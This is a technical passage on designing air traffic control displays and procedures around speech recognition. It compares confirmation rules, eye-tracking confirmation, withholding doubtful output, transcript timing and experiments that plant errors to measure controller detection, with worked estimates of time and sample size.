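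An air navigation service provider that monitors its speech recognition by counting how often controllers correct the labels could mistake less checking for better accuracy. For example, if the software gets 30 entries in 1,000 wrong and controllers correct 70% of them, they make 21 corrections and leave nine errors. If the software is no better a year later, but controllers check less and correct only 30%, they make nine corrections and leave 21 errors. The provider could conclude from the fall in corrections that the software's error rate had more than halved, when the number of errors left in the labels had more than doubled.

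## Display and procedure designs that keep the spoken instruction authoritative

If a provider cannot tell from the number of corrections whether controllers still check the labels, the displays and procedures have to encourage checking and limit the harm when checking fails. They should also ensure that when a display and a spoken clearance differ, people follow the clearance and correct the display. Designers have proposed many ways to do this but have rarely compared them.

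### When a recognised value becomes valid

A value can become valid when the controller clicks to accept it, after a set time unless the controller rejects it, or as soon as it appears, and researchers have tried all three rules. In AcListant-Strips, an early DLR simulation, controllers had to confirm the software's output. The Vienna controllers had ten seconds to object, and the controllers in the 2019 trial did not have to confirm values. None of these trials compared the rules with each other, but each rule's drawbacks can be roughly calculated.

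Suppose a controller gives 300 commands an hour, and the software gets 270 right, gets 9 wrong and leaves 21 blank. Controllers in a simulation gave about 1.3 commands per call (Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea, 2021, *Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition*), so 300 commands would mean about 230 calls. One click can accept all the values from a call. The Vienna controllers took 2.4 seconds to open a menu and choose a value, so a single click might take half that, or 1.2 seconds.

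| Rule | Extra clicks per hour | Time for these clicks | What happens to a false value that the controller overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid after a click | 230 | 4.6 minutes | Becomes valid when the controller clicks without reading it |
| Valid after ten seconds | 0 | 0 | Becomes valid after ten seconds |
| Valid at once | 0 | 0 | Other functions can use it immediately |
| Deleted unless clicked | 230 | 4.6 minutes | Becomes valid after a careless click, or disappears and leaves a missing entry |

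Under every rule, repairing all 30 failures would add 1.6 minutes at the Vienna controllers' pace. Reading the 279 displayed values would take nearly five minutes at one second each. Entering all 300 commands by mouse would take 12 minutes.

Clicking a displayed value takes about as long as reading it. A controller in a hurry can skip the reading but not the clicking, so the click rule enforces only the step that finds no errors. Only one displayed value in 31 is false, so clicking can easily become a habit. A false value that a controller has clicked may also look more trustworthy to a colleague than one that nobody has clicked.

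Ohneiser and colleagues report that controllers disliked having to click a check mark to confirm every entry, which they considered unnecessary when the software was usually right. The check mark also sat in a corner of the label, so controllers had to move the mouse and their eyes away from the values. In later trials, controllers said they would prefer a period for corrections followed by automatic entry (Ohneiser, 2026, *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions*). This preference is about convenience and does not show that they would use the period to check the values.

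Controllers still had a lower workload under the click rule than with manual entry. In AcListant-Strips, the workload score was 87.0 when controllers entered everything by mouse and 74.2 when software made the entries and controllers corrected and confirmed them by mouse. When they used a touch-sensitive device for corrections and confirmations, the score was 78.5. But with the touch device they completed a secondary task in 15% less time than with the mouse, and their labels had 7.5% fewer inconsistencies, which lasted ten seconds less. The input device can therefore affect how long a wrong value stays on the screen, even if controllers find the faster one more tiring.

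A timer has to give the controller long enough to read the value without disturbing other functions. Suppose a value appears at the end of the controller's call, the readback takes four or five seconds, and the aircraft starts to climb three seconds after that. At 1,500 feet a minute, it will have climbed 300 feet, the limit for a level bust, about 20 seconds after the value appeared. If cleared-level monitoring uses only valid values and the controller has not yet accepted the new level, the monitoring may warn of a correct climb. Under the click rule, the controller would therefore have about 20 seconds to accept each level.

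A ten-second timer avoids these false warnings but leaves only five or six seconds to read the text after the readback, and the next aircraft may call in that time. A 15-second timer would roughly double the reading time and still end before the warning. The Vienna trial did not compare the two. Controllers in the remote tower trial were satisfied with a similar ten-second rule, but some reported a tendency to rely too much on the software when it worked well.

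Deleting unconfirmed values can create more errors than it prevents. If the controller forgets one confirmation click in 20, about 13 correct values disappear every hour, compared with nine false values in total.

A mixed rule, in which controllers confirm only altitude commands and the other values use the timer, might work better. Altitude commands made up 31% of label commands in the supported Vienna runs, so confirming them would take about 93 clicks an hour, or less than two minutes. Frankfurt's developers dropped a similar idea after their failure analysis, but that analysis covered aircraft on the ground, where a wrong entry has different consequences from a wrong level in the air. The mixed rule would not stop controllers from clicking out of habit, but it would require fewer clicks and reserve them for the values that keep aircraft apart vertically.

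### Marking what the software has entered

The Vienna display and the one Ohneiser and colleagues used both showed a new value in a special colour until it was valid. The colour reminds the controller who gave the instruction to check the value, but a controller who takes over later does not see the colour.

A small mark could stay on each value until someone confirms it. But if controllers confirm few values, nearly every label will have the mark and controllers will stop noticing it. The mark would be more informative if it appeared only on levels, especially under the mixed rule, where an unconfirmed level would be an exception. No trial described here has compared displays with and without such a mark.

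Controllers can check only what the display shows, and in 2019 it did not show whether a turn was left or right, which the software often confused. Suppose an aircraft is flying east and the controller says "turn left heading three six zero", a 90-degree turn to the north. If the software records a right turn, the label still shows 360, but a program that predicts the flight path will predict a 270-degree turn. At the usual three degrees a second, the predicted turn will last 90 seconds instead of 30 and will be on the wrong side of the aircraft's track.

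An arrow beside the heading would make the error visible. Showing conditions such as "when ready", which change when a pilot may act, would do the same for errors in timing. If there is no room for such details, the software should not pass them on to other functions. This rule is based on errors found in the 2019 recordings, but nobody in that trial tested whether an arrow would have helped controllers catch them.

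Two results suggest putting each transcribed value in the field where the controller would otherwise enter it by hand. The remote tower display showed the full transcript of each call in the picture of the airport, and all ten controllers said they had looked at it only out of curiosity. In the Vienna trial, controllers left more entries missing in the one label line that they had to open. If the rule requires a click, the controller should click on the value itself, because a check mark in the corner draws the eyes away from it.

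### Withholding doubtful output

Software can leave out results that are probably wrong. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes the simple rules the Frankfurt system used to do this. An aircraft cannot taxi to two destinations, so if the software found two in one call, it discarded both. It also discarded a left turn and a right turn with no other command between them. If it found a pushback and a taxi destination together, it kept only the pushback, because the destination was usually wrong.

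Such rules work like the 2019 plausibility check, which greatly reduced the command error rate on the same recordings. They are weakest when the controller gives an unusual instruction, as in an emergency or a thunderstorm, because the software is then more likely to discard a correct result. Kleinert and colleagues recommend testing these situations in the simulator, where researchers can create them safely.

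The software could show a question mark in the altitude field when it recognises the aircraft and the type of command but has low confidence in the value, so that a discarded command does not go unnoticed. This design proposal would need a test of how many question marks controllers tolerate.

Another option is to show the doubtful value and mark it as uncertain. Suppose the software marks 28 of the 279 displayed values, and these include six of the nine errors. About one marked value in five is wrong, so checking them is worthwhile. The other 251 values contain three errors, or one in 84. Controllers would probably check the marked values and treat the rest as correct, which would make the remaining errors harder to find.

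If the software withheld the same 28 values, the controller would spend about 90 seconds an hour entering them by hand. This would remove six errors without relying on the controller to judge doubtful values. Showing the values would save most of that typing, because 22 of the 28 are right, but for levels the extra 90 seconds seems worthwhile. Either method fails if the software gives its mistakes high confidence scores, which it may do with accents or place names it has not learned.

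The most cautious design highlights the aircraft and enters no commands, so it cannot put a false level in a label, but it saves no typing. Controllers may also be poor judges of its accuracy. In the remote tower trial, the Austrian controllers rated callsign recognition 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than the Lithuanian controllers, although the software's recognition rate was two percentage points lower for the Austrians.

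Highlighting can also help controllers check a system that fills in commands. In the remote tower trial, the callsign lit up while the controller was still talking. If the wrong aircraft lights up, the controller has a few seconds' warning that the values may go to the wrong flight. The software could make this check easier by waiting until the end of the call to enter anything. Researchers should test early highlighting directly by deliberately highlighting the wrong aircraft and counting how often controllers notice.

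### Eye tracking and prompts to look

A timer allows a value to become valid when the controller has never seen it. Eye tracking can prevent this. DLR developed a prototype, which Salomea (2021), in *Integration of Eye-Tracking and Assistant Based Speech Recognition*, describes as a way to reduce manual work without seriously disrupting the controller. It works as follows:

1. A recognised value appears in yellow in the label, and an infrared eye tracker below the screen records where the controller is looking.
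2. If the controller does not look at the label, a frame appears around it and changes colour every five seconds, from white to yellow, light blue and dark blue.
3. After 25 seconds without a look, the software discards the value.
4. If the controller looks at the label in time, the frame turns green and the controller has ten seconds to make corrections.
5. After these ten seconds, the value becomes valid.

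Resting the mouse on the label also counts as looking, because the eye tracker may lose track of a controller who moves around.

Ohneiser and colleagues tested the prototype in May 2021 with one licensed controller and one former trainee. Each handled 38 arrivals to Düsseldorf in about an hour, once with the eye tracker and once with clicks. The method worked, and they call it a promising alternative to manual confirmation. But a fault delayed the display by about a second. The software also filtered out almost all misrecognised commands before they reached the screen, so the participants had hardly any errors to find, and the trial could not show whether looking led them to correct any. In his 2026 thesis, Ohneiser still cites only this trial in support of the method.

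A look at a label doesn't show that the controller checked a value on it. The eye tracker was accurate to about a centimetre, which is enough to identify the label but not to tell whether the controller read the speed or the altitude. Controllers also look at labels for other reasons. The tracker recorded several thousand fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) in each run, and 42% of them were on labels. If a run had 3,000 fixations in 45 minutes, the controller looked at a label about every two seconds. With ten aircraft on the screen, the controller would look at each label about every 20 seconds during normal monitoring. Many false values would therefore pass the test even if the controller never tried to check them.

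Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, distinguish three ways in which controllers miss visual warnings. A controller may fail to detect the warning ("ordinary blindness"), look at it without seeing it, or see it but misinterpret it. Li and Li used eye tracking and machine learning in a simulated control environment to tell these failures apart, and they argue that each needs its own countermeasure. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, also classify missed warnings with eye-tracking measures.

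Both works concern warnings, which are designed to stand out. A wrong level in a label looks normal, so controllers are probably even more likely to look at it without noticing the error. A coloured frame can help a controller who has not looked at the label, but not one who reads 5,000 and no longer remembers saying 4,000.

The frames may also lose their effect, because nearly all of them would draw attention to correct values. They appear when the controller has not looked, and about 97% of the displayed values are right. In another trial Ohneiser describes, five Hungarian controllers reported a lower workload and better situation awareness with gradually stronger cues than without them. But those cues pointed to events that needed attention, such as handovers and conflicts.

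The long waiting times could also cause false level warnings. A controller who first looks after 24 seconds has ten more seconds to correct the value, so a new level may not become valid for 34 seconds, and a climbing aircraft could trigger a warning before then. Cleared-level monitoring would have to account for waiting values, or the whole process would have to be shorter.

Ohneiser and colleagues also used eye and mouse movements to predict which aircraft the controller would call next. When only the three most likely aircraft were considered, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 25. But if this method is combined with gaze confirmation, the same gaze could both cause an error and confirm it. For example, if a controller looks at aircraft C while talking to aircraft A, the software becomes more likely to assign the command to C, and the controller's continued gaze at C could then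 confirm the wrong entry.

Software could give controllers more to do when their attention drops. In a trial of a future control room where controllers mainly monitor traffic, DLR and its partners measured the brain activity of 14 Italian controllers, and the software returned tasks to them when their alertness fell. According to Ohneiser, alertness scores had fallen by 21% after 40 minutes with this system and by almost 50% without it. Speech recognition software could similarly leave some flight levels for the controller to enter by hand during quiet periods. The trial supports the general idea, but it measured alertness, not whether controllers noticed false values.

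### Hearing before reading

A written value can influence what a person believes they heard. Procedures can reduce this risk by making people judge the spoken words first.

For controllers, the software could show the pilot's transcript or a mismatch alarm only after the controller has had time to judge the readback. The controller and the software would then check it separately, and each could catch errors that the other missed. The delay would have to be short because a crew with the wrong level may already be climbing. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft would climb 50 feet during a two-second delay. This design follows from research on automation bias, but none of the trials described here tested it.

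Software could also wait until the end of the readback before showing the controller's command, so that the controller can listen to the pilot before reading the label. But controllers may think the software has missed the command, as they did in 2019, and enter it themselves. Highlighting the aircraft at once would show that the software had detected the call. The delay would also use up four or five of the 20 seconds available before a false level warning.

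Audio replay lets the controller check the transcript against the call itself instead of relying on memory, which is especially useful after a slip of the tongue. A controller who meant flight level 200 but said 210 may mistake the software's correct entry for a recognition error and change it to 200, while the crew climbs to 210. Replaying the call would show that the clearance was wrong and that the controller needed to speak to the crew. Without replay, the controller should ask the crew to confirm the level before changing an unexpected entry.

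Replaying one call takes about 4.5 seconds, so replaying the calls behind nine false values an hour would take a controller about 40 seconds. But in heavy traffic, when people are speaking on the frequency 70% of the time, most replays would overlap with a live call. A replay button in the label would therefore suit quiet periods and shift changes better than the busiest minutes. Replay also does not remove noise, so an unclear call may still be unclear. The trials with simulation pilots support showing the words of recent calls, which avoided some requests for repeats, but they did not include replay.

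If the transcript differs from what either pilot heard, or if they are unsure what they heard, the crew should ask the controller to "say again" and not rely on the text. With the accuracy in the earlier cockpit example, the crew's hearing and the text would differ in about one clearance in 20. On a frequency with 300 clearances an hour, the resulting 15 requests would take a little over two minutes, or one-eighth of the free time if the frequency is busy for 70% of the hour. The rule is workable if transcripts are accurate, but with poor transcripts crews would block the frequency or stop asking.

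The rule also has to cover instructions that the software has missed or not yet displayed. In those cases, the latest spoken instruction counts, as it did for the Cessna pilots who heard a controller cancel a text message.

The software can support the rule by showing the text only after the crew finishes the readback and releases the transmit button. The pilots would then have to read back what they heard, and the text could reveal a mishearing afterwards. A crew that struggled to understand the call would not have the text when they were most tempted to use it, and would have to ask for a repeat.

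Two pilots should also read the text independently. A 2013 recommendation for data link has crews read a message silently and then aloud. The order matters because a pilot who hears a colleague say "five thousand" is more likely to see 5,000 on the screen. For a transcript, one pilot would first read back the clearance from what they heard. Both would then read the text silently, and one would read the value aloud for the other to compare with the selected altitude. The recommendation concerns messages that are themselves the clearance, so it supports only the silent reading in this procedure. A pilot flying alone has no one to provide the second check.

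### Testing a design with planted errors

Researchers can test any of these designs by planting errors. After the recogniser transcribes a command correctly, a program changes the output before it reaches the screen, for example from 200 to 210, and records the time. The planted errors should include wrong values, commands for the wrong aircraft and missing entries. They should be believable, and all controllers should face similar ones at similar moments. The researchers also have to count the recogniser's own errors in the total.

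The total error rate should match what controllers will meet in service, since people check less when errors are rare. This makes the test long. The number of planted errors needed for each design is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that controllers detect with the two designs. The number 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% probability of finding a real one. To distinguish 50% detection from 70%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 errors for each design.

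The following table shows how long this would take at 300 commands an hour.

| Detection rates to distinguish | Errors per design | Hours per design if 1% of commands are wrong | Hours per design if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 128 | 43 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 30 | 10 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 12 | 4 |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice, a careful controller will catch most errors and a careless one will miss most, so several errors shown to one person provide less information than the same number shown to different people. If each controller sees m errors and the correlation between a controller's results is r, the researchers should multiply the required number of errors by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With six errors per controller and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so they would need about 137 errors, or 23 controllers working for two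 hours with each design. Having the same controllers use both designs can reduce the number needed because it removes some of the differences between people.

The Vienna trial had about 6,400 label commands with speech support. Planting errors in 1% of them would have produced 64 errors, enough for only a 65% chance of distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 70% one, even if the errors were independent. The eye-tracking trial averaged 180 commands in each analysed run, so at the 1% rate its two runs with the eye tracker would have contained about four errors, too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate.

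Detection rates alone can mislead, so researchers should also measure how long controllers take to correct an error and whether they do so before the value becomes valid. The results should include errors that controllers never correct, because averaging only the corrected ones would make a poor design look fast.

Evaluations of these designs should also count false corrections, in which a controller changes a correct value. If controllers wrongly changed 1% of 270 correct values an hour, they would create about three new errors, as many as a system with a 1% error rate makes. A design that prompts more checking could therefore add new errors while removing others.

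Some scenarios should test whether controllers still rely on the clearance they spoke when they miss a transcription error. If a label shows 210 after the controller has cleared the aircraft to 200, researchers can have another aircraft request one of these levels and see which one the controller treats as free. They can also pause the simulation and ask what level the controller gave. A controller who answers 210 has missed the error and now remembers the label instead of the clearance.

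Finally, the test should include the software failing without warning. If it stops filling in labels, researchers can count how many of the roughly 50 commands given in the next ten minutes are missing and how long the controller takes to notice. For a readback alarm, simulation pilots would repeat 2% of clearances wrongly, or six an hour, while the alarm stays silent. Comparing the errors these controllers catch with those caught by colleagues who never had an alarm would show whether they had stopped listening. At six errors an hour, detecting a difference between catching 50% and catching 70% would take about 15 hours, as the table suggests for a system with 2% wrong commands.
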